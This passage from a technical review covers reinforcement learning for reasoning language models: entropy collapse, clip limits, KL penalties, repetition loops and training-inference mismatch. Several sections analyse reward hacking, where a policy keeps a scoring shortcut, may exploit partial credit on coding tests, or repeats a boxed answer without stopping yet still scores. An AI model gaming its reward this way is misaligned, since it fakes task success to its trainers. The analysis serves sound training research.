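A close fit between entropy and accuracy doesn't show that models gain accuracy by losing entropy, because both change quickly at first and then level off. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by holding entropy near its starting level while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an uncontrolled run, which had improved sharply and then levelled off. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy over training also varied by benchmark. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding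 benchmark, and 0.05 on AIME 2025.

These results are compatible with the formula as a description of runs without entropy control, which is how Cui and colleagues present it. They also say it may not hold for other models and training data. But a policy can improve without losing entropy.

Some of the early decline in entropy may still be useful, so preventing all of it might slow learning. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) attributes the first gains in accuracy to lower entropy in wrong responses. Later gains depend more on reinforcing high-entropy tokens, especially near the end of a response.

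### Whether a narrowed policy keeps its shortcuts

Entropy collapse is a training failure rather than a reward exploit, because the verifier can score every response correctly and the policy gets no extra reward for producing less varied responses. Reward usually stops rising in a collapsed run. However, collapse could make an existing exploit harder to remove.

Suppose a policy uses a shortcut in 99% of rollouts, and the designers change the scoring rule so that the shortcut scores 0. In 85% of groups of 16, every rollout still uses the shortcut, so they all score 0 and the advantages remain zero. With 256 questions per step, about 38 groups would include a rollout that doesn't use the shortcut, which is probably enough for the policy to change. If the policy used the shortcut in 99.99% of rollouts, only about one step in three would include any such rollout.

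The available evidence is close to this case but does not show it directly. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made the policy more confident in both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap in confidence between the two. Lowering entropy further made this worse. A narrowed policy can therefore concentrate on wrong answers, but this differs from the case here because those answers earn no reward.

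In *Scaling Up RL*, training at a temperature of 0.6 lowered both the reward and AIME accuracy. NVIDIA's researchers suspected "overexploitation of suboptimal generation patterns", but a pattern that lowers the reward is not an exploit. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images. After its entropy collapsed, the agent repeated a narrow set of research behaviours, and its reward stopped rising. None of these teams corrected a known exploit at different levels of entropy and measured how quickly it faded.

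### Why a symmetric clip favours likely tokens

Clipping adds to the narrowing because it caps each token's increase in proportion to its current probability. In *DAPO*'s example, with the usual limit of 0.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while one at 0.9 is unrestricted. The unlikely token would need at least 22 rounds to reach 0.5. *DAPO* reports that the tokens affected by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

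DAPO's fix, clip-higher, raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 in one round and 0.5 in 16. The team left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let updates push unlikely tokens towards zero. In DAPO's run, entropy recovered and the rollouts became more varied.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. The upper limit stops the probability of unlikely tokens from rising, while the lower limit stops it from falling further. Jin and colleagues confirmed the pattern by changing one limit at a time. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 made entropy increase. Loosening the lower limit to 0.28 made the entropy collapse worse, and tightening it to 0.12 made the collapse milder.

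With clipping removed altogether, entropy stayed higher than with the usual limits but still declined. Clipping therefore speeds up the collapse but is not its only cause. Clip-higher has no effect when a team makes only one update per round.

Raising entropy by adjusting the clip limits doesn't always improve learning. In *Scaling Up RL*, setting the clip's lower limit to 0.1 kept entropy higher than setting it to 0.2, but the policy learned less. The best validation score came from a lower limit of 0.2 and an upper limit of 0.4.

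### What dynamic sampling does

DAPO's other response to uniform groups is dynamic sampling, which replaces questions whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect until the batch is full. Without this step, fewer questions contribute to the update as the policy improves, which makes the update smaller and noisier. If 40% of questions give uniform scores, only about 307 in a batch of 512 contribute. To fill the batch with useful questions, the system has to sample about 853 questions.

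This extra sampling may add less time than it seems, because the slowest responses largely determine how long a round takes. *DAPO* reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling, and NVIDIA's team also found that it sped up learning. Skywork removed uniform groups partly because they add nothing to the reward part of the update but can still contribute to a KL penalty or entropy bonus, which gives those terms too much influence.

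Dynamic sampling doesn't prevent entropy collapse, however. Cui and colleagues filtered out uniform groups in their runs, and entropy still fell to near zero. The method keeps the batch full of questions the policy sometimes answers correctly, but it can't recover a solution that the policy no longer samples. It also requires extra sampling. If 90% of questions gave uniform scores, filling a batch of 512 would take 5,120 questions.

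### Extra updates, batch size and temperature

He et al. studied what else speeds up entropy collapse, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In each round, their baseline sampled 16 rollouts for each of 64 questions and made one update. Entropy fell gradually, and after 2,700 steps the model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024.

With two or four updates per round, entropy dropped to very low values within a few steps, and test accuracy stopped improving consistently. This happened whether the team split the rollouts into smaller batches or used the whole set several times. After the first update, the rollouts come from a slightly older version of the policy, which makes them off-policy data.

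Smaller batches also make updates noisier, so the team tested whether noise caused the collapse. Entropy didn't collapse in runs with only 32 or 16 questions and one update per round, and these runs eventually beat those with equally small batches but several updates per round. Raising the number of questions per round to 256 while keeping four updates didn't prevent the collapse, which may even have come faster.

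The extra updates are tempting because they add little training time. Over 1,000 steps, runs with one, two and four updates per round took 116, 114 and 118 hours, since sampling took most of the time.

Jin and colleagues found that off-policy updates amplified the clipping limits' effect on entropy. With both limits at 0.2, more updates made entropy fall faster, but with an upper limit of 0.28, they made it rise faster. More updates also raised the training reward, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one point.

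Sampling more rollouts had little effect on entropy in experiments by He and colleagues, who tried 16, 32 and 64 questions per round and groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, with one update per round. The larger batches and groups did improve test accuracy. Jin and colleagues found, however, that training on a less varied set of questions generally left the policy with lower entropy.

Temperature affects variety more directly because it changes the sampling probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 97.5% and 2.5% at 0.6, and 86% and 14% at 1.2. Skywork settled on 1.0, while NVIDIA used 1.2. In *Scaling Up RL*, the low-temperature run earned more reward at first, but the run at 1.2 improved steadily and overtook it. A high temperature also worked better late in training.

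But a higher temperature only delayed the fall in entropy. Although it makes the sampled rollouts more varied, the updates can still reinforce the likely tokens until they dominate at that temperature too. In *SCOPE-RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly found that entropy declined at every temperature they tried on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with only slight differences in its path.

### Holding entropy above a target

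An older remedy adds an entropy bonus to the training objective, but the right weight is hard to find. He et al. tried five fixed weights. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005 and above, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner with larger weights. In another comparison, with a weight of 0.001, entropy fell on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another.

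They therefore let the weight change during training. With a target entropy of 0.2, the rule is

$$
\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & e_k\le 0.2\\ 0 & e_k>0.2\end{cases}
\qquad
c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+0.005 & e_k<0.2\\ c_k-0.005 & e_k>0.2\end{cases}
$$

where e_k is the entropy at step k, α_k is the weight of the bonus, and c starts at 0. If entropy stays below 0.2 for three steps, c rises to 0.015. Once entropy recovers, the bonus switches off and c starts to fall. (The Skywork report requires the weight to be non-negative, so the code presumably stops c from falling below 0, although the formula doesn't include this.)

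An average entropy of 0.2 is still low. If every token were a choice between two options, it would mean a split of about 95% to 5%. In real responses, most tokens are nearly certain and a few are much less certain.

The controller generally kept entropy above the target throughout training of Skywork's mathematics model, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. In a run with four updates per round, it also prevented collapse and improved test accuracy, but entropy was unstable. He and colleagues recommend the controller only for one or two updates per round.

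*Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, compares plain GRPO, run without a KL penalty, with three remedies for entropy collapse: a KL penalty of 0.0001, clip-higher, and an adaptive entropy bonus modelled on Skywork's. In the plain run, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low. All three remedies reduced the collapse to some degree.

The researchers considered the adaptive bonus the most flexible but disliked having another sensitive setting to tune. They combined clip-higher with the KL penalty because they found these more robust when starting from a capable model. They don't report how much accuracy each remedy added, so the evidence for their choice is mainly about entropy and stability.

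### The dispute over the KL penalty

The KL penalty can preserve entropy because it discourages the policy from dropping tokens that the reference copy still uses. If the reference gives a token a 10% probability and the policy has reduced it to 1%, the penalty pushes the policy to raise it back toward 10%. But the penalty also discourages useful changes, and the open groups disagree about whether to keep it.

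*DAPO* drops the KL penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. He et al. also dropped it, after an experiment in which they trained a model with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 in the first stage, then continued training with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy moved rapidly back towards the reference model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved.

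NVIDIA's researchers argue in *Scaling Up RL* that arguments against the penalty often apply to base models. This can't explain their disagreement with Skywork, since both teams started from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

The strength of the penalty and the age of the reference model are more likely explanations. NVIDIA's penalty was a tenth as large as Skywork's, and NVIDIA's team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy because the penalty increasingly dominated the loss during training. In Skywork's second stage, the reference was still the model from before the first stage, so the penalty worked against everything the policy had learned since then.

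Cui and colleagues also found that penalizing divergence from a reference model kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. Together with Skywork's result, this suggests that stable entropy alone isn't a good reason to keep the penalty. NVIDIA's results suggest that a weak penalty with a recent reference can avoid most of the harm. Nobody has varied the penalty's weight and the reference's age separately on the same starting model, so the matter isn't settled.

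### Which tokens drive the collapse

Later work tried to find the tokens responsible for entropy collapse, so that a fix could leave the rest of the update unchanged. Cui and colleagues scored each sampled token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. In the first step on Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654.

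They tried two ways of limiting these tokens. Clip-Cov removes a small random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update. KL-Cov penalises divergence on the highest-scoring tokens, measured from the policy that produced the rollouts rather than from a fixed reference copy. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
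| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher at 0.28 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov penalised at most 0.2% of tokens but kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where plain GRPO plateaued. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more unused ability to explore.

Other researchers attribute entropy collapse to tokens in correct responses. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UloRL* that the policy overtrains on tokens it has already mastered, which they define as tokens in correct responses with a probability of at least 99%. When they left these tokens out of the update, entropy rose over time in all three models they tested. Entropy stayed steady when they left the tokens out only if a response's entropy was below a target. Jin and colleagues also identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause, and control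 entropy by reweighting those tokens in the loss.

These accounts seem to conflict, because the highest scores in the first study almost certainly belong to unlikely tokens in wrong responses. With eight rollouts per question, no advantage can exceed about 2.65, so a likely token could reach a score of 5.654 only if its log-probability were more than 2 above the average. The policy would then have to be about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens at every position.

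Both kinds of token fit the covariance formula, however. The effect of a token depends on its probability as well as the sign of its advantage:

| Response | Token was already likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the token gains probability | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Wrong, so the token loses probability | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Du and colleagues removed mastered tokens, which each reduce entropy only slightly but appear many times in a response. The extreme scores that Cui and colleagues found probably came from unlikely tokens in wrong answers, which are rarer but can each reduce entropy a lot.

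The experiments in *SCOPE-RL* fit the same pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues added 64 rollouts at a different temperature to the usual 4,096. At a high temperature, which produces more unlikely tokens, learning from correct rollouts raised entropy and learning from wrong ones lowered it. At a low temperature, the effects reversed, but learning from wrong rollouts also made the reward collapse.

The method adds only correct rollouts, which it samples at a higher temperature when entropy is below its target and at a lower temperature when entropy is above it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 51.6% with plain GRPO, 52.4% with KL-Cov, and 54.8% with this method. The gains on two other models were about two points.

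### When entropy rises out of control

Several of these remedies can cause the opposite failure, in which entropy keeps rising and responses become incoherent. DAPO reported rising entropy and gibberish in very long responses when it averaged the loss within each response. An entropy bonus can also cause this failure, and He and colleagues suspect the reason is that the bonus applies to the whole vocabulary, which can raise the probability of many irrelevant tokens.

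An entropy bonus can reward nonsense more than sensible exploration. Suppose the policy is certain of the next token, and training moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. Giving it all to one sensible alternative produces an entropy of 0.056 nats. Spreading it evenly over 10,000 irrelevant tokens produces 0.148 nats, so the bonus is more than twice as large. If probability were spread this way at every position, a 5,000-token response would contain about 50 irrelevant tokens.

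The failure could then reinforce itself, because as more responses become incoherent, more groups have a score of 0 for every response and provide no signal to correct the policy. The entropy bonus still acts on those groups unless the team removes them.

The point at which entropy takes off varies between projects. Cui and colleagues found that a fixed bonus of 0.005 kept entropy stable, though it didn't improve on other methods, while the same weight caused a breakdown at Skywork. Clip-higher is just as hard to transfer:

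| Run | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | 0.28 | entropy recovered and accuracy improved |
| Skywork, by He and colleagues | 0.25 or 0.265 | entropy fell more slowly and accuracy improved |
| Skywork, by He and colleagues | 0.28 | entropy rose sharply without better accuracy |
| Du and colleagues | 0.28 | entropy rose out of control |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.28 | early gains, then instability and decline |
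| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.4 | best validation score among the settings tested |
| *SCOPE-RL* | 0.4 | average accuracy of 47.3%, against 51.6% for plain GRPO |

The number of updates per round doesn't explain these differences. DAPO made 16 and did well with an upper clip of 0.28, while Skywork made four and did badly. NVIDIA's KL penalty may have helped its run tolerate 0.4, but JustRL kept entropy stable with a raised upper clip and no KL penalty. The starting model and training questions probably matter too, since the same entropy bonus had opposite effects in Skywork's runs on two different datasets.

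Wang, Li and colleagues also used their method to hold entropy at different levels, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate level.

### Detecting collapse and rolling back

A team can wait for signs of collapse and return to an earlier checkpoint instead of controlling entropy from the start. Tai and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their nine-billion-parameter research agent. A language model judged the agent's answers, and each attempt could involve up to 75 rounds of tool use. After the first stage, collecting the rollouts for one training step took about 25 minutes on average, so continuing a stalled run took a lot of time.

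Their system compares moving averages of entropy and answer quality. It signals a collapse if, over several checks, entropy has fallen by more than a set amount while answer quality has barely changed. The answer-quality condition keeps the system from treating every fall in entropy as a failure. But a policy that has learned to answer its training questions correctly could trigger the same alarm, because its entropy would also fall and its score would level off.

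After the alarm, the system restores the policy and optimizer state from before the collapse, then raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate by a quarter. Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense because the collapsed policy may no longer sample the alternatives that the bonus is meant to encourage.

Tai and colleagues restarted their run from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the new branch scored higher on validation questions than the original. This suggests the original branch had stalled before reaching the limit of what the agent could learn.

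The size of the improvement is uncertain. The team reports only five steps after the restart, and it changed the entropy bonus and learning rate together. The final validation run, which scored 42.3%, allowed 75 rounds of tool use, while a test limited to 50 rounds gave 35.7%. If the earlier validation runs had a lower limit, some of the apparent gain came from the extra rounds.

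## Repetition and sudden decline late in long runs

Tai and colleagues restarted their agent once, but NVIDIA's researchers made restarts a routine part of training. Their July 2025 paper, *Scaling Up RL*, describes how they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, what they changed for each run, and what went wrong.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

The model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA trained it further on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, such as writing an essay in exactly three paragraphs. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs. Throughout, the team tracked validation scores on a mix of AIME 2024, Codeforces, science questions, instruction following and a graph-colouring puzzle.

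| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started with four task types, without instruction following, and an 8K limit | Responses shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; near the end, training became unstable and scores fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again while length stayed fairly steady |
| 3 | Added instruction following | Responses suddenly lengthened because the model repeated its answers and didn't stop |
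| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that didn't end properly | Responses became slightly shorter; gains eventually levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Sampled 32 rollouts per question instead of 16, with two hard resets | Scores and response length rose together |
| 8 | Raised the limit to 16K and returned to 16 rollouts | The model adapted quickly, with small gains on AIME and larger ones in other subjects |

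When the team let Run 1 continue, its Codeforces score dropped sharply. NVIDIA doesn't describe the failing programs, so the cause is uncertain. The model may have been exploiting the coding reward, which was the fraction of test cases passed, because a program can pass the easy ones without solving the problem. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on volunteers' computers, rejects partial credit for this reason.

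But Run 2 used the same reward, and its scores kept improving. If the policy had been exploiting partial credit, the same reward should have encouraged the exploit again, so a fault in the optimisation is more likely. The evidence would be stronger if NVIDIA had said whether Run 2 began from a checkpoint saved before or after the drop.

### How a response can fail to stop

A language model ends its response by producing an end token. If it doesn't produce one, it keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. In Run 3, the model gave its answer and then repeated it without producing the end token.

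NVIDIA doesn't explain why this habit persisted through training, but its reward rules suggest a reason. On math problems, a response scored 1 if either of two checking programs accepted its answer. Most truncated responses end before giving an answer, but one that boxes the right answer and then repeats it until the length limit cuts it off can still score 1.

Suppose two of the four rollouts in a group are right and two are wrong. One of the right ones repeats its answer until it reaches the length limit, and the other three stop normally. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The end token appears in one right response and two wrong ones, so its advantages sum to −1, while the decision to repeat has an advantage of +1. The same parameters control stopping after right and wrong answers, so this update can make repetition more likely even though repeating earned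 no extra reward. Other groups may have the opposite effect, but an answer-only reward does not consistently reinforce stopping.

A penalty for a missing end token creates that preference, though it may need to be large. With a penalty of 0.5, the rewards in this group become 1, 0.5, 0, 0, and the repeating response still has an advantage of +0.30. If all four responses were right, the same penalty would give it an advantage of −1.73. NVIDIA doesn't report the size of its penalty or how often responses failed to stop before and after the penalty was added.

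NVIDIA reports the repeated answers, the missing end token, the sudden growth in length and the modest shortening after the penalty, which support part of this explanation. It doesn't report how the repeating responses scored, so it is an inference that they received full marks. The inference is plausible because NVIDIA needed a separate penalty, whereas a score of 0 would already have discouraged the repetition.

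The new instruction-following data may also have contributed. If a prompt set a minimum word count, for example, the model could earn reward by repeating itself. NVIDIA doesn't say that its data contained such prompts, and it doesn't blame the data for the failure. The repetition was an exploit only if it earned more reward than stopping would have. If both earned the same, the reward just failed to penalize repetition.

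### What a hard reset changes

A hard reset replaces the reference copy used for the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. It also clears the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size and direction of each update. NVIDIA used hard resets when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving.

For each sampled token, NVIDIA calculates the penalty from x, the reference's probability divided by the policy's:

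$$
D=x-\ln x-1
$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference gives it 10%, then x is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.81. The penalty grows much faster for tokens whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero. If a sampled token is 100 times more likely under the reference than under the policy, the penalty is 94.4, so a few such tokens can make the average spike.

With a fixed reference, the penalty limits even changes that improve accuracy. NVIDIA says the policy changed less as the penalty's share of the loss grew. That share is weak evidence because the advantages in a group cancel out, so at the first update the reward part of the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large. Skywork's second-stage experiment is better evidence that an outdated reference can limit a policy's improvement.

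A reset brings the penalty to zero and lets the policy move away from its new starting point. In NVIDIA's run, coding performance recovered after a reset. The team changed the reference and the optimiser state together, so the recovery could have come from either. The later recipe in NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* replaces the reference without clearing the optimiser state. This suggests that clearing it isn't essential, although the recipe also differs in other ways.

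If the reference moves, the penalty no longer limits total drift. For example, if the penalty keeps every token within five times its reference probability, a token that starts at 0.001 can't exceed 0.005 with a fixed reference. With three resets, each after the token has reached its current maximum, it can reach 0.625. A reset can also preserve unwanted behavior. If the policy already repeats answers often, so will the new reference, and the penalty will then make the repetition harder to remove.

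Penalising drift from a recent version of the policy still protects against sudden changes. *CPGD* (2025) found that clipping alone did not prevent large policy shifts once the KL penalty was removed, and its GRPO run collapsed partway through. GRPO stayed stable when drift from the previous policy was penalised.

ProRL v2 replaces the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL penalty spikes or validation stalls. NVIDIA describes the new reference in one place as the best checkpoint so far and in another as the current policy. The best checkpoint would be safer, because the current policy may already have started to decline.

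The same recipe adds a length penalty that follows a cosine curve and switches on and off, for example 100 updates on and 500 off. If the penalty ran from 0 for an empty response to −1 at an 8,192-token limit, a response of 2,048 tokens would lose 0.15, one of 4,096 would lose 0.5, and one that repeated itself to the limit would lose 1. NVIDIA switches the penalty off to avoid trapping the model at short or fixed lengths, but nothing discourages repetition during those long stretches. The post reports better accuracy after 3,000 steps than the earlier model reached after 2,000, but it does not measure repetition.

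Even with these measures, the model stagnated or began to get worse after thousands of steps, according to NVIDIA's later post *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

### Repetition and garbled text in larger models

The Chinese company MiniMax had similar problems with a model of 456 billion parameters. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), complex prompts led to very long, repetitive responses whose large gradients could destabilise training. Searching for repeated strings didn't work well because the repetition took many forms. The team noticed that once the model entered a loop, it gave each token a very high probability, so they stopped a response after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99.

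Ordinary reasoning should almost never trigger this rule. If 99% of normal tokens passed the threshold independently of one another, the chance of 3,000 in a row would be less than one in ten trillion. Real tokens aren't independent, however, and a response that copies a long document word for word might also trigger the rule. MiniMax says the rule prevented instability and saved sampling time. Unlike NVIDIA's penalty, it stops the loop before the text can enter the update.

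MiniMax also saw the final parts of responses become garbled late in training at each length limit, as it raised the limit from 40K tokens to 80K in five increments. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its text a lower probability, rose at the same time. Repetition instead lowers perplexity, because a looping model assigns its next token a probability close to 1.

The team traced the nonsense to wrong responses, which grew longer much faster than right ones and reached the length limit sooner. Near that limit, most tokens therefore came from wrong responses, and most updates lowered the probability of the sampled token. These updates don't identify a better token, so some of the lost probability can go to irrelevant ones.

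*DAPO* attributed the gibberish in its runs to averaging the loss per response, but MiniMax was already using a token-level loss and attributed the imbalance to that loss and GRPO's advantage normalisation. Both explanations can be right because each way of averaging has its own bias. Long wrong responses can dominate a token-level loss, most easily at length limits of 40K tokens or more.

MiniMax combined the two kinds of averaging, stopped repetitive responses early and tightened its limits on large updates. It also reduced the share of synthetic reasoning problems, which had begun to produce repetitive outputs. The paper doesn't measure the effect of each change separately.

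INTELLECT-2 reports a slower decline. Its two 32-billion-parameter test models had steadily rising gradient norms, meaning the updates were getting larger, while smaller models stayed stable. Entropy fell at first, then began to rise after about 150 steps, and every test run collapsed soon afterwards. A stronger KL penalty delayed the collapse but slowed learning. Limiting the gradient norm to between 0.05 and 0.1 also delayed the collapse but did not solve the problem.

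One cause was that ordinary clipping does not limit the probability ratio when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen since sampling. At a ratio of 100 and an advantage of −0.58, the token contributes −58 to the objective. The team capped the ratio at 4 in such cases, which reduces the contribution in this example to −2.3, and training became much more stable.

QwQ-32B, the model the team chose for its main run, became unstable sooner than an R1 imitator built on the same pretrained model. The team suspects that QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning made it more fragile. If so, long training may make later training harder, which would fit NVIDIA's experience. However, the comparison covers only two models, and they differ in more than their amount of reinforcement learning.

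*INTELLECT-2* also reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model became unstable and its reward collapsed when the team used torch.compile, a tool that speeds up model code. Without the tool, the same setup ran stably for 1,200 steps. The team suspected a single faulty routine and turned the tool off everywhere.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

Software can cause late collapse even when it has no obvious bug. Most teams sample rollouts with a fast inference program, such as vLLM, and calculate updates with a separate training program. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, which researchers call the training-inference mismatch.

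The results differ because the two programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In BF16, the number format most teams use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078 after rounding.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through, and this affects every later layer.

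Small differences can also build up over a response. If one program's log-probability were 0.001 higher than the other's on every token, its probability for an 8,000-token response would be about 3,000 times higher. If the differences were the same size but random in direction, they would mostly cancel, and the two probabilities would typically differ by a factor of only about 1.09.

Let μ be the policy as the sampling program computes it and π the policy as the training program computes it. Training should average over responses from π, but the rollouts come from μ. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's contribution by π(y)/μ(y):

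$$
\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]
$$

Omitting the weight biases the update, but including it can let a few responses on which the programs disagree strongly dominate the update and make it very noisy. Li and Liu (2025) treat this bias and variance as separate ways for training to fail.

In an early case at MiniMax, the reward would not grow, and the team traced the problem to rounding in the model's output layer. Using 32-bit numbers there raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from roughly 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to rise. Khatri and colleagues made the same change to their baseline, and its estimated ceiling on held-out questions rose from 52% to 61%. However, removing the change from their finished recipe moved the ceiling by no more than their margin of error. That recipe also used a capped form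 of importance sampling, which may have made the extra precision less important.

In August, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the mismatch turns supposedly on-policy training into off-policy training, and they proposed capping the correction weights. A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, described four collapsed runs of a 14-billion-parameter model that used tools. Gradient norms exploded after a period of stable learning, and the standard fixes didn't help. Designs with one update per round and with several failed in the same way, so the team looked for a cause outside the algorithm.

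### Changing only the sampling program

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest test of the mismatch. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match those of the training program, and compares it with vLLM using the same model, reward and algorithm.

In one experiment, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters received one update per round. With vLLM, performance improved until step 280 and then declined. The average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the reward and score reached 0.753 and 0.534.

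A second experiment applied GRPO to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with four updates per round. GRPO needs to know how likely each token was when the policy sampled it. A team can take that figure from the sampling program's records or have the training program calculate it again. Neither choice prevented failure:

| Setup | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed at about 0.93 |
| vLLM, with recorded probabilities | fell to about 0.4 |
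| vLLM, with recalculated probabilities | fell from 0.87 to about 0.4 by step 650, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665 |

Recalculating the probabilities removes the difference between the two programs from the GRPO formula, but the rollouts still come from the other program. Using the recorded probabilities accounts for this, but the update still improves the policy as the training program computes it. In a short test with recorded probabilities, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction after an update, for example falling despite a positive advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

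When the training program recalculated the probabilities, the usual KL measurements stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama model, but the experiments covered only mathematics.

The INTELLECT-2 team recalculated its probabilities because vLLM's were numerically unstable. The mismatch may therefore have contributed to INTELLECT-2's collapses, though nobody has tested this. The rollouts also came from a policy at least two steps old, but in the team's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a delay of up to four steps did no visible harm.

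### Better precision, smaller weights or smaller updates

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the BF16 number format is the root cause of the mismatch. FP16 also uses 16 bits and represents values eight times more finely than BF16, but has a much smaller range. In their measurements on long responses, using FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

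To test the effect on training, the experiment used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should therefore eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. Each round sampled 8 responses to each of 64 questions and made four updates.

| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16 | 73% or 84%, depending on the training library | collapsed |
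| GRPO in BF16 with a cap on each token's correction weight | 82% or 88% | collapsed later |
| GRPO in BF16, leaving out responses with extreme weights | 95% | stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient in FP16 | 99% | stable |

In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities grew before the collapse. Eventually, some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, even though both used the same weights.

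Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that precision is not the whole explanation. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mismatch and the collapse both appeared at around step 300. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low without changing the software, and FP16 did not prevent collapse in their test. The two explanations are compatible if rounding creates the mismatch and large, noisy updates move the weights to a region where the same rounding has a bigger effect.

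Keeping the learning rate low throughout would waste time early in training, so Zhang and colleagues look for a warning sign. In two of their models, average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They multiply the step of this jump by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, down to a tenth of its original value. The first cut came at step 204 for the 4-billion-parameter model and step 160 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Both runs then stayed stable and reached higher peak scores. This warning sign applies only to runs like these, since longer responses have accompanied healthy learning elsewhere, including in NVIDIA's Runs 6 and 7.

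Capping the weights has given inconsistent results. A cap on each token's weight was the only correction that prevented collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it failed in Qi and colleagues' experiment. In the VeXact comparison, the best correction combined such a cap with rejecting whole responses on which the programs disagreed too much, and it closely matched the run without a mismatch. No single correction has proved reliable across these experiments, which used different starting models and questions.

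Stability also depends on the threshold. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) introduces IcePop, which ignores any token whose weight falls outside a fixed range. With a range of 0.5 to 5, it removed only one or two tokens per thousand and prevented the crash that occurred in the baseline within 600 updates. Narrowing the range to 0.5–2 made training unstable immediately.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed limits can miss disagreements about high-probability tokens. The paper measures disagreement by comparing the odds that the two programs give a token. If the odds differ by a factor of 3, a token with a training probability of 10% has a weight of 2.8, while one with a probability of 99% has a weight of only 1.02. A cap of 2 would affect only the first token, though the programs disagree equally about both. The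 paper's method uses a tighter cap for tokens with higher probabilities. It had the best average score on all three mixture-of-experts models tested.

Other fixes address the cause of the disagreement. For mixture-of-experts models, *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records which sub-networks each token used during sampling and makes the training program use the same ones. VeXact matches every calculation, but its fixed order of operations makes it somewhat slower.

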